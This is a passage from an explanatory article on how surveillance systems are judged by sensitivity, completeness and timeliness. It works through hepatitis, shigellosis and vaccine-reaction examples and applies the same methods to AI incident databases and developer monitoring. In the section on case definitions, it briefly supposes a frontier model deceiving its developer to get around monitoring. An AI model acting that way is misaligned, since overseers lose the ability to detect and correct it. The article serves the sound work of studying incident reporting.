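# Evaluating Harm Surveillance Systems by Sensitivity, Completeness and Timeliness

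## What surveillance systems are and how health agencies judge them

Public health surveillance is the routine work of finding out who is falling ill or getting hurt, where, and from what. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published guidance since 1988 on judging how well a surveillance system does this. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001) defines surveillance as continuing, organised work in which an agency gathers data on a "health-related event", interprets them and circulates the results so that people can act to reduce illness and death. The event can be an infection, a chronic disease, an injury, a toxic exposure or a habit such as smoking. This definition excludes a single study, because the work must be continuing, and an archive that nobody consults, because the results must reach people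 who can act on them.

Agencies evaluate these systems because a count alone does not show how well the system counted. If a system reports forty cases, those may be all the cases that occurred or only a tenth of them.

### One case, from infection to action

A man who catches hepatitis A, a viral infection of the liver, feels ill some weeks later. He may assume he has a stomach bug and stay at home. If he sees a doctor, she has to suspect hepatitis and order the right blood test, and then she or the laboratory has to report the result. The report goes through the county and state health departments to CDC. *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* (Klaucke, Buehler and colleagues, 1988) described how, in some US states, a public health nurse promptly investigated every report of hepatitis A and referred at-risk family members for protective treatment.

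Klaucke and colleagues named three conditions for a case to get this far: the person seeks care, someone makes the diagnosis, and someone reports it. Losses along the way multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a region catch hepatitis A in a year. Of these, 700 develop symptoms, doctors diagnose 400, and 200 of the diagnoses reach the health department. The system has found

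700/1,000 × 400/700 × 200/400 = 20% of the infections.

In the example, doctors failed to report half of the cases they diagnosed, but perfect reporting would have raised the share of infections reported to only 40%. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) handbook *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014) uses "under-ascertainment" for infections that nobody diagnoses (600 here) and "underreporting" for diagnoses that nobody passes on (200). The two problems need different remedies, because reminding doctors of their legal duty to report does not help detect infections in people who never see a doctor.

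### Case definitions and ways of collecting reports

A surveillance system needs a case definition, which is a written rule for what it counts. The definition can draw on symptoms, laboratory results, facts about person, place and time, and behaviour. European definitions also grade cases by certainty. A possible case needs only symptoms and signs, a probable case needs supporting evidence such as a link to a known case, and a confirmed case needs a laboratory result. When investigating a particular outbreak, investigators add a period, a place and a population to the definition. A standard definition lets two regions compare their counts, which might otherwise differ only because their definitions are worded differently.

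Some harms fit such rules less easily than infections do. In *Evaluating Behavioral Health Surveillance Systems*, Azofeifa, Stroup and colleagues (2018) adapted the CDC criteria to drug use, drinking and mental illness. They kept the existing criteria and added population coverage and informatics capabilities. They also had to widen the definition of a case to include thoughts, such as thinking about suicide, and policy changes, such as a new price for alcohol. Some of these may have no gold standard, meaning a trusted measure to check the system's results against.

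In passive collection, the agency waits for doctors, laboratories and hospitals to send reports, while in active collection its staff contact these sources and ask for them. Vermont compared the two methods by having a health department employee telephone a random sample of medical practices every week to ask about selected diseases, alongside its existing passive system.

In Kentucky in 1983, active collection of hepatitis A reports cost $3,764 for staff and $535 for telephone calls. It found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more, at a cost of about $600 per prevented case. German and colleagues cite a comparison in which active collection raised the share of cases found but did not make reporting any faster.

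### The CDC guidelines and their nine attributes

The 1988 guidelines listed seven attributes for an evaluator to examine. By 2001 health data were moving onto computer networks, and CDC wanted guidance that covered shared data standards, electronic exchange and emerging diseases. The 2001 update lists nine attributes. It added stability and made data quality a separate attribute; Klaucke and colleagues had treated data quality as part of representativeness.

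| Attribute | What the evaluator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | How many steps, organisations and checks lie between an event and a usable record? |
| Flexibility | Can the system take on a new disease or a changed definition at little extra cost? |
| Data quality | How many details are blank or wrong? |
| Acceptability | Are people and organisations willing to take part? |
| Sensitivity | What share of real events does the system detect? |
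| Predictive value positive (PVP) | What share of reported events are real? |
| Representativeness | Do the reported events match all events in time, place and people affected? |
| Timeliness | How long does it take to get from one step to the next? |
| Stability | Does the system run without failure, and is it there when people need it? |

CDC's own databases show why stability is on the list. Varma (2026), in *Bet on the optimists*, reports that academic researchers looked at 82 public CDC databases that had been updated regularly and found that 38 were no longer being updated.

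German and colleagues do not expect a system to do well on all nine attributes, because improving one can weaken another and nearly every improvement costs money. Extra checks, for example, raise the quality of the data but slow the reports down. The evaluator therefore starts from the system's purpose. A system that sends a nurse to every hepatitis patient's family needs fast reports that are mostly right, because each false one wastes a visit. A system for following long-term trends can be slower and miss many cases, provided that it misses about the same share every year. A bioterrorism alarm has to catch a very rare event early, and its operators have to put up with many false alarms.

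That last purpose led to a supplement, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (2004). Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues wrote it when the threat of terrorism had pushed health departments to build new detection systems that nobody had shown to be useful. It focuses on how early a system detects an outbreak and how often its signals are right.

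As of 2026, the 2001 guidelines still seem to be CDC's general text on evaluating surveillance. CDC (2024) replaced the 1999 framework that German and colleagues took their evaluation steps from, but that framework covers all kinds of health programmes. *Surveillance Evaluation Matters* (2026), an editorial in a journal on outbreaks and surveillance, has only three references, including the 2001 CDC guidelines and a 2006 World Health Organization (WHO) guide.

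In Europe, ECDC still lists the 2014 handbook as public health guidance, but its newer documents are mostly about what systems should do. The mid-term revision of ECDC's *Long-term surveillance framework, 2021–2027* (2025) adds pilot projects with new data sources such as electronic health records. For flu, COVID-19 and similar infections, *Integrated respiratory virus surveillance guidance for the EU/EEA* (Alexakis, Barbezange and colleagues, 2026) advises authorities to settle their objectives before choosing a mix of systems to meet them, and to set aside time and money for continuous performance monitoring and periodic in-depth evaluation. WHO now focuses on national capacity, and the benchmarks in its *Surveillance* cover early warning, the verification and investigation of events, and the analysis and sharing of information.

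### The two-by-two table

Sensitivity and PVP are calculated from the same table, which sorts events by whether they were real and whether the system received a report. The table below does this for the hepatitis example, with 50 false reports added.

| | Real case | Not a real case |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | A = 200 | B = 50 |
| **Not reported** | C = 800 | (not used) |

All the real cases together are A + C, and the system found A of them. All the reports together are A + B, and A of them were right. Hence:

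- Sensitivity = A/(A + C) = 200/1,000 = 20%
- PVP = A/(A + B) = 200/250 = 80%

A health department that looked only at its own files would see the 80% and might be satisfied. It can work out A and B by checking the reports it holds, but it needs information from outside the system to learn C, so sensitivity is much harder to measure than PVP. Klaucke and colleagues give a real example of measuring PVP. Researchers reviewed the charts of 1,604 patients admitted to seven hospitals with a stroke-related diagnosis and confirmed a stroke in 903, a PVP of 56%. Those charts do not show how many stroke patients were admitted under other diagnoses.

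The fourth cell would hold everyone who had no hepatitis and was not reported. Researchers evaluating medical tests use this cell to calculate specificity, the share of non-cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. Brazil and colleagues hold that specificity does not apply to systems that count individual cases, and the arithmetic supports their view. If the region has a million inhabitants, specificity is 99.995% and would hardly change if the number of false reports doubled.

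A looser case definition alone usually raises sensitivity but lowers PVP. Suppose the department starts to accept reports based on symptoms alone and receives 250 more, of which 100 are real cases it previously missed. Sensitivity rises to 30% (300 of 1,000) and PVP falls to 60% (300 of 500). A better test could improve both figures.

The table also shows why trends in reports are reliable only if sensitivity stays steady. If the system finds 20% of cases every year and true reports rise from 200 to 300, infections have risen from 1,000 to 1,500. But if doctors have started testing more people and the system now finds 30% of cases, the 300 reports come from the same 1,000 infections as before. Greater awareness of a disease can also increase reports without an increase in infections, so outbreak investigators often begin by checking whether a rise is an artefact of this kind.

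### Two kinds of completeness, two kinds of detection

"Completeness" has two meanings in this literature, and a system can score high on one and low on the other. Completeness of reporting is the share of events that reached the system out of all those that should have. Brazil and colleagues call it external completeness and apply it only to the reporting step, so in the example it is 200 of 400 diagnosed cases, or 50%. The same 200 cases are 20% of all infections. Both figures are correct, so a published figure is of little use without its denominator.

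Completeness of records (internal completeness in the handbook) is the share of required details filled in on the reports received. It is much easier to measure, since an evaluator only has to count the blanks. In the tuberculosis data that EU countries sent to ECDC for 2010, 99% of records gave the patient's age and 24% gave HIV status. If all 250 hepatitis reports were fully filled in, completeness of records would be 100% even though the system had missed 800 people.

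A system can detect individual cases or outbreaks, which are rises in a disease above its usual level. For outbreaks, sensitivity means the share that the system detects, and it can be far higher than the share of cases detected. If one case in five is reported, an outbreak of 100 cases still produces about 20 reports, enough to stand out where two a week is normal. A system can also detect cases but miss the outbreak that connects them. In Minnesota, after laboratories began to identify subtypes of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, the state found outbreaks that it would otherwise have overlooked, because the subtypes showed which cases belonged together.

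What a system can detect also depends on how common its signal is. Sudden limp paralysis is rare and serious, so health workers can treat a single patient with it as a suspected case of polio and start an investigation. Fever and cough are too common for that, so systems that track them, or pharmacy sales and school absences, look for an unusual excess. Buehler and colleagues warn that such systems, when built to detect terrorist attacks, are not meant to find single cases or small outbreaks. Even a clear statistical excess is only a reason to look further, and the health department judges whether it is an outbreak.

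### How AI incidents come to light

The best-known public records of harm from AI systems depend on the news. Contributors send the AI Incident Database (AIID) articles, legal filings and social media posts, which human editors review and group by incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Collection is largely passive, since most contributors send in what they happen to read, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), actively searches the press and held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform that processes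 over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about AI, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter as a separate event, so AIM probably counts some incidents more than once. The OECD also accepts that AIM likely captures only a subset of incidents and hazards.

Other reports come from the companies themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines. California's SB 53 puts a narrower duty on developers of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Developers also monitor their own systems, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield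 and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers they use. Automatic classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs during use, and slower, more thorough classifiers then check the flagged exchanges. Developers also review the logs periodically for failures that the classifiers missed. Automated monitoring does not catch every incident. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services, people had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

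These sources use different case definitions. AIID accepts an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The EU's "serious incident" also requires actual harm, of listed kinds such as death or serious damage to property. California's "critical safety incident" includes some events that have harmed nobody. For example, a frontier model in ordinary use might deceive its developer to get around monitoring, and so make a catastrophe materially more likely, without anyone being harmed. The developer would have to report this in California, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition. AIM would record it as a hazard if a newspaper had written about it, and AIID's editors might accept it as a near harm.

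## Measuring sensitivity against a fuller record of events

In the hepatitis example, the share of infections found was the product of the shares that got through each step. For any event that someone has to notice, recognise as the kind that counts and then report, the formula is:

Sensitivity = P(noticed) × P(recognised, if noticed) × P(reported, if recognised)

The last factor, completeness of reporting, has to cover all recognised events. If hospital doctors report 90% of the hepatitis cases they diagnose but family doctors report only 40%, an evaluator who has studied only hospitals will overestimate completeness.

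The product can be low even when no single factor is. If each of three steps keeps 80% of events, the system finds 51% of them. With five steps, it finds 33% if each keeps 80%, and 17% if each keeps 70%.

### Where the losses occur

CDC's *Lesson 5*, a teaching text on surveillance, gives figures for shigellosis, a bacterial infection that causes diarrhoea. They come from research on US surveillance in 1975.

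| Step | People left, of 100 infected | Chance of passing this step |
|---|---|---|
| Had symptoms | 76 | 76% |
| Saw a doctor | 28 | 37% |
| Had a sample cultured | 9 | 32% |
| Tested positive | 7 | 78% |
| Reported to the local health department | 6 | 86% |

Reporting was the strongest step in this chain. If doctors and laboratories had reported every positive test, the department would have heard of seven infections instead of six. It would have heard of about 19 if doctors had taken samples from all 28 patients and the later steps had worked as before. A health department that wants to find more shigellosis should therefore start by getting doctors to sample more patients.

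The researchers concluded that the national count of reported cases should be multiplied by 20 to estimate infections. Other researchers have proposed multipliers of 38 for infections that cause diarrhoea without blood, 20 for those that cause bloody diarrhoea and two for those that typically cause severe illness. These correspond to sensitivities of about 3%, 5% and 50%, so a multiplier for one disease can be badly wrong for another.

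The first step can also limit the sensitivity of the whole system. Only about one in five dengue cases has symptoms, according to *Estimating the prevalence of infectious diseases from under-reported age-dependent compulsorily notification databases*. A system that detects only patients with symptoms therefore cannot find more than about 20% of dengue infections, however diligent the doctors are.

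CDC lists reasons that health workers give for not reporting cases. Some do not know which diseases they must report, or assume that the laboratory will report them. Others find the forms tedious or believe that the health department does nothing with them. Health workers also under-report adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and what health workers know and think about reporting.

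German and colleagues extend the same reasoning to telephone surveys, where a person must own a telephone, be at home, agree to take part, understand the questions and be willing to answer them. The reasoning also applies to AI harms. For a harm to enter AIID, someone has to notice it and recognise that an AI system played a part. Then someone has to publish an account, a contributor has to submit it and an editor has to accept it. Recognition may well be the step most likely to fail. A rejected job applicant knows about the rejection but may not know that software ranked the applications. Sidhu and colleagues add that companies may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly, and must then rely entirely on reports from the people affected.

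### Matching events one by one

Measuring every step separately takes a lot of work, so evaluators more often compare the system with a reference record, a fuller list of events collected for another purpose, and count how many of those events the system also contains. One of the larger studies of this kind is *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011).

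For the reference record, the researchers took every patient at eight large health care systems whose standard diagnosis code corresponded to one of 53 reportable diseases. These systems handled 32% of the state's inpatient visits and 23% of its outpatient visits. The researchers left out diseases such as syphilis and gonorrhoea, whose cases they could not match because the state's database had not kept patient identifiers for them throughout the period.

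Next they looked for each hospital patient in the state's files by Social Security number, or by a key combining letters from the name, the date of birth and a disease code. They counted a patient who came back with the same disease within 31 days (a year for tuberculosis) only once. They also excluded patients reported before the hospital's diagnosis, because the state already knew about those cases.

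Of 594 patients with a code for salmonellosis, a common form of food poisoning, 263 were in the state's files, so completeness was 44%. The other 331 are the missed cases, cell C in the two-by-two table.

The last step is an interval, because another period or another set of hospitals would have given a somewhat different figure. For a share p of n events, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is

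p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For salmonellosis, the interval is 0.443 ± 0.040, or 40% to 48%. The approximation fails when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, so statisticians use other methods in those cases. The study had three patients with a dangerous *E. coli* infection, and the state knew about one of them. The estimated sensitivity is 33%, but the interval runs from 4% to 85%, so we learn almost nothing about the true sensitivity.

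Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues tried to improve such weak estimates by pulling them towards the average for similar diseases. Completeness was below 50% for every disease before this adjustment and for 49 of the 53 after it. The four exceptions were human rabies, staphylococcal food poisoning and two *Vibrio* infections. They are somewhat suspect because the state had no report of any of the patients coded for them. For one of the *Vibrio* infections, the adjustment raised completeness from none of two patients to 82%.

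Completeness also varied between the health care systems, from 1.8% to 29.7%, with a median of 8%, so a single system would have been a poor guide to completeness across the state.

### Errors in the reference record

A reference record can contain events that never happened. The North Carolina hospitals had coded nine patients as having smallpox, which no longer exists in the wild, and 32 as having paralytic polio. False entries make the surveillance system look less sensitive than it is, because nobody could have reported a case that did not occur.

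The effect may be large for tuberculosis. The state's files held 100 of 1,439 coded patients, or 7%. In a separate study, the researchers compared codes with full medical records and found that only 29% of tuberculosis codes were correct. If the same share of codes was correct here, about 417 of the patients had tuberculosis. Completeness would then be 24%, provided all 100 reported patients were among them.

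The reference record can also omit real events, and this error is harder to see. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues could not measure how many infected patients the hospitals had failed to code. Let r be the share of all real events that are in the reference record. Then

True sensitivity = r × (share the system found among events in the record) + (1 − r) × (share it found among events missing from the record)

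A matching study measures only the first of the two shares. If the two shares are equal, the study gives the right answer on average, even when half of all events are missing from the reference record. They usually differ, because a severe event is more likely to end up in any record. The invented figures below show how this difference affects the result.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
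| Real events | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by the system | 200 | 30 | 230 |
| In the reference record | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| In both | 180 | 6 | 186 |

The system's true sensitivity is 23%, but the matching study would give 186 of 480, or 39%. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval around 39% without bringing it closer to 23%. Calculating sensitivity separately for severe and mild events removes the bias in this example (50% and 5%, both correct), but the evaluator still needs to know how many events of each kind there were to calculate overall sensitivity. A matching study can also underestimate sensitivity if the reference record draws mainly on sources that the system does not reach.

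*Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) compared two records of patients with meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection. The city's health department knew of 1,300 patients, and a state database of hospital discharges listed 1,525. Only 631 were in both, so the department had found 41% of the hospital patients (95% interval 40% to 43%). But it also knew of 669 patients whom the researchers did not find in the hospital database. Some may have been real cases with a different code, and others may have been in both records but not matched because of an error such as a wrong date of birth. When the researchers checked hospital charts for 2008 to 2010, a third of the hospital records lacked documentation to support them. The narrow interval around 41% allows for chance but not for errors in the records or in matching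 them.

### What studies of health reporting have found

The North Carolina results are low compared with earlier research. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies published between 1970 and 1999, with 56 measurements for 21 diseases. Completeness ranged from 9% to 99% and depended more on the disease than on the place, period or study design. The mean was 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis combined, and 49% for all other diseases. CDC notes that completeness is higher where local programmes actively look for cases, as they do for the first group. False hospital codes probably explain some of the gap between these figures and North Carolina's, most obviously for tuberculosis.

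Doctors report a much smaller share of the harm that medicines cause. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. In general practice, the median share unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. Across the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median share unreported was 85%.

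These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Doyle and colleagues. A doctor who has diagnosed measles knows what to report, but a doctor who sees a rash must first suspect that a medicine caused it. A search for drug reactions therefore includes reactions that doctors did not recognize, while a list of diagnosed infections leaves out unrecognized cases.

Matching is impossible when an evaluator has no names to match. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, compared rates instead. VAERS is the national US system to which doctors, manufacturers and the public can report health problems after a vaccination. For a reference, the researchers used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to health outcomes in the electronic records of several large health care organisations. They calculated

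Sensitivity = rate of reports to VAERS / rate of cases in the Datalink

VAERS received 1.31 reports of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) per million doses of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The Datalink showed 5.14 cases per million doses, which gives VAERS a sensitivity of 25%. Across seven vaccines, its sensitivity for anaphylaxis ranged from 13% to 76%. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, it ranged from 12% to 64% across three vaccines. An earlier study found that VAERS received reports of under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

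The highest of these figures are the least reliable because they rest on very few cases. The 76% for anaphylaxis after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine rests on about three cases in the Datalink. The reference rate behind the 64% for a human papillomavirus vaccine rests on a single case in about 2.8 million doses. A standard 95% interval for one observed case runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 cases, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 11%, and the data give no useful upper limit. The VAERS rate for that vaccine also included patients who fell ill up to 200 days after vaccination, while the Datalink rate stopped at 42 days. A ratio of rates can exceed 100%, which cannot happen when an evaluator matches events to a reference list.

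The study's comparison of military and civilian men is more informative. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after the pandemic vaccine, sensitivity was 55% among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. The vaccine and the reference rate were the same for both groups, and Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's policy on reporting to VAERS may explain the higher figure. However, the comparison is based on only five military and eight civilian reports.

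### AIID and California's collision reports

Most kinds of AI harm have no reference record. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test how well AIID reflects what happens on the road.

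The paper compares monthly counts of autonomous vehicle incidents in the AIID, 75 in total, with the monthly number of collisions reported to the DMV. The AIID counts ranged from 0 to 4 and the DMV counts from 0 to 22. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025. Those dates span only 74 months, but the paper's percentages fit 85, so the starting date is probably wrong.

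The correlation between the two series was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Press reports can appear well after a collision, so the researchers also shifted one series relative to the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months, which is 13 of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, given how often each phase occurred. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

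κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which AIID had no incident. The method assigned these months to the phase "no evidenced occurrence" in the AIID series but assigned no month of the DMV series to that phase, so the two series could not match in those months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched a third of the time.

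These results are good evidence against using monthly AIID counts to measure how many self-driving cars crash in California. They do not give AIID's sensitivity, because the researchers compared totals and did not check whether any particular collision was in both records. If the DMV received 10, 20, 10 and 20 reports in four months and AIID listed 1, 2, 1 and 2 of the same collisions, the correlation would be perfect and the sensitivity would be 10%. If AIID instead listed 1, 2, 1 and 2 crashes from other states, the correlation would still be perfect, but the sensitivity would be zero.

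A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. If the DMV received eight reports in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and each collision had the same 10% chance of entering AIID, the correlation would be only about 0.5, because chance would cause much of the variation in the small AIID counts. The actual correlation is well below that, which suggests that something besides chance weakens it, but the comparison cannot show what. The counts do give an upper limit for the busiest month, when the DMV recorded 22 collisions. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, so it held at most 18% of those collisions if each incident was a single collision.

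One likely reason for the weak correlation is that the two records cover different events. AIID includes crashes of Tesla cars, whose drivers were supposed to supervise them, and some events outside California, neither of which should appear in the DMV's reports on autonomous testing. Abraham and colleagues describe removing these incidents only for a later exercise, in which experts read the individual AIID reports. The experts picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's departure after an accident in 2023. This suggests that AIID holds some of the most consequential events, but the evidence is weak because people who follow the industry already knew its history.

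The California DMV's record also has gaps. The DMV issues permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, which is regular operation. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, applies the ten-day rule to vehicles operating under the two testing permits. Collisions can therefore drop out of the mandatory record when a company moves from testing to regular service, just as newspapers take more interest in them. *CA AB3061*, from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, proposed requiring reports during both testing and deployment. New DMV rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled.

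Other agencies hold some of the missing records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission received crash reports for vehicles with its deployment permit but not for those with its driverless pilot permit. The researchers filled the gap with crash reports companies had sent to the federal road safety agency. A reference record for AIID would probably have to combine sources in the same way.

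With such a record, an evaluator could run the North Carolina procedure on AIID. The evaluator would first limit both lists to the same kind of event, for example collisions in California between 2022 and 2024 with no human driver in control. They would then search AIID for each collision by date, place and company, and have a second person check doubtful matches. If AIID held 12 of 400 collisions, its sensitivity would be 3%, with a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 5%.

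That figure would mostly reflect minor collisions, because the DMV's rule covers any collision that damages property and newspapers rarely report minor damage. The evaluator would therefore want separate figures for collisions that injured or killed someone. Matching would also show which AIID incidents are missing from the official reports. Matching would need a rule for grouped events, since an AIID entry that covers five collisions could count as one match or five. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

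### Who reports failures in AI cloud services

Companies that run AI systems have records that outsiders lack. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Automated monitors raised 61.7% of them, and people such as engineers and customers raised the 38.3% mentioned earlier. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people raised only 13.7%.

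The researchers offer several explanations. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents they raised, compared with 74 in the other services.

False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents from monitors and 6.6% of those from people. Monitors account for about 61% of the real incidents, so excluding false alarms hardly changes their share.

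Monitors were the first to raise 61% of known incidents, but their sensitivity also depends on how many incidents went unnoticed. Of 1,000 known incidents, monitors would have raised about 610 first. If monitors and people both missed another 500, the monitors' share would fall to 610 of 1,500, or 41%. The study cannot estimate how many incidents went unnoticed, so 61% is the most that monitors can have raised first. They might later have caught some of the incidents that people reported before them, but the published percentages do not show how often that happened.

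The figure also covers mainly technical breakdowns. Among the serious incidents that the researchers examined in depth, about half were slow or failing services and more than a third were failed deployments. In 14.5% the service ran normally but returned bad output, and only 3.8% were faults in the filters meant to block harmful content (some of which had blocked harmless requests). One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not go off when a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, because the call itself succeeds. Users often report bad output, but they can only do so if they realise that the answer is wrong.

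## Estimating missed events from overlapping lists

When no reference record exists, as with most kinds of AI harm, an evaluator can use capture–recapture, which estimates the total number of events from the overlap between incomplete lists. The name comes from zoology, where a biologist catches some fish, marks them, returns them to the lake and later takes a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake.

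*Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* dates the method's use in human populations to 1949. That year, the statisticians C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming published a comparison of two lists of births and deaths from an area near Calcutta. One list came from the official registrar and the other from house-to-house interviews. They used the overlap to estimate how many births and deaths both lists had missed.

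### From the overlap to the total

Suppose list 1 holds 60 events, list 2 holds 50, and 20 events are on both. List 2 therefore contains a third of the events on list 1. If it is just as likely to contain an event that list 1 missed, it contains a third of all events, and its 50 events are a third of the total, N:

overlap / list 1 = list 2 / N

N = (list 1 × list 2) / overlap = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

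Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different events, so about 60 of the estimated 150 are missing from both. The estimated sensitivity is 40% for list 1 (60/150) and 33% for list 2 (50/150). A matching study that used list 1 as its reference record would give the same 33% for list 2 (20/60) and would depend on the same assumption.

The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count:

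N = (list 1 + 1)(list 2 + 1)/(overlap + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51/21 − 1 ≈ 147

The usual approximation to its variance, with n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

This gives a 95% interval of 109 to 186. A real example has a larger overlap and a narrower interval. In Wallonia, in southern Belgium, doctors notified 29 cases of a severe lung infection in 2012 and hospital laboratories knew of 40, with 26 on both lists. *Legionnaires’ disease* used Chapman's formula to estimate a total of 45 cases (95% interval 41 to 48), so notification was about 65% complete and only two cases were missing from both lists.

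When lists overlap little, a single match can change the estimate greatly. Lists of 60 and 50 events that share three give an estimated total of 1,000 by the simple formula, but 1,500 if they share two. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* reports a wide interval from three lists of patients and gives their low overlap as a likely reason.

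### The assumptions

The population must be closed, meaning both lists draw on the same events from the same place and period, and no event drops out before the second list can include it. The evaluator must match entries between the lists correctly. The lists must be independent, so that an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. On at least one list, every event must have had the same chance of inclusion. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which compared hospital records with reports of drug side effects, adds that every case must be real and both lists must use the same case definition.

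Matching errors usually raise the estimate. If the evaluator overlooks five of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. False entries also raise it, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If ten of the 60 events on list 1 never happened, the estimate should be 50 × 50/20 = 125.

One list with equal chances is enough because a random third of all events will include about a third of any other list, however selective that other list is. The estimate goes wrong when both lists favour the same events. In the earlier example of 1,000 severe and mild events, the system found 230, the reference record held 480 and 186 were in both. Capture–recapture would give 230 × 480/186 = 594 events instead of 1,000. As with the matching study, separate calculations remove the error:

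- Severe events: 200 × 360/180 = 400
- Mild events: 30 × 120/6 = 600

Chandra Sekar and Deming already recommended dividing the population into groups of similar events in this way. This works only if the evaluator knows which characteristics affect an event's chance of being listed and the lists record them.

Researchers do not always check these assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine capture–recapture studies that used French hospital data, eight of which had only two lists. The review records no checks for a study of hantavirus or for one of deaths from a fungal infection. A study of malaria deaths checked the case definition, independence and equal chances of capture.

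### Events that neither list can include

Dividing events into groups does not help when one group has no chance of entering either list. Suppose 300 events occur, of which 100 are newsworthy. Two databases that rely on the news hold 60 and 50 of these, and they share 30. The estimate is

60 × 50/30 = 100

The databases together contain 80 events, so the evaluator would conclude that they had missed 20, when they had actually missed 220. The calculation correctly estimates the number of newsworthy events, but the 200 others do not appear in any of the three counts. Estimating them as a separate group would require dividing zero by zero.

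Readers cannot detect the problem from the interval either. Chapman's formula gives an interval of 84 to 115, much narrower than the 109 to 186 in the example where the method worked. A large overlap makes an estimate look precise whether the lists are nearly complete or draw on the same sources.

### What a third list adds

With two lists, an evaluator cannot tell from the counts whether the lists are independent. A third list makes it possible to allow for some dependence. Each event then belongs to one of eight groups, according to which lists it is on. The evaluator can count seven of them and has to estimate the eighth, the events on no list. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum:

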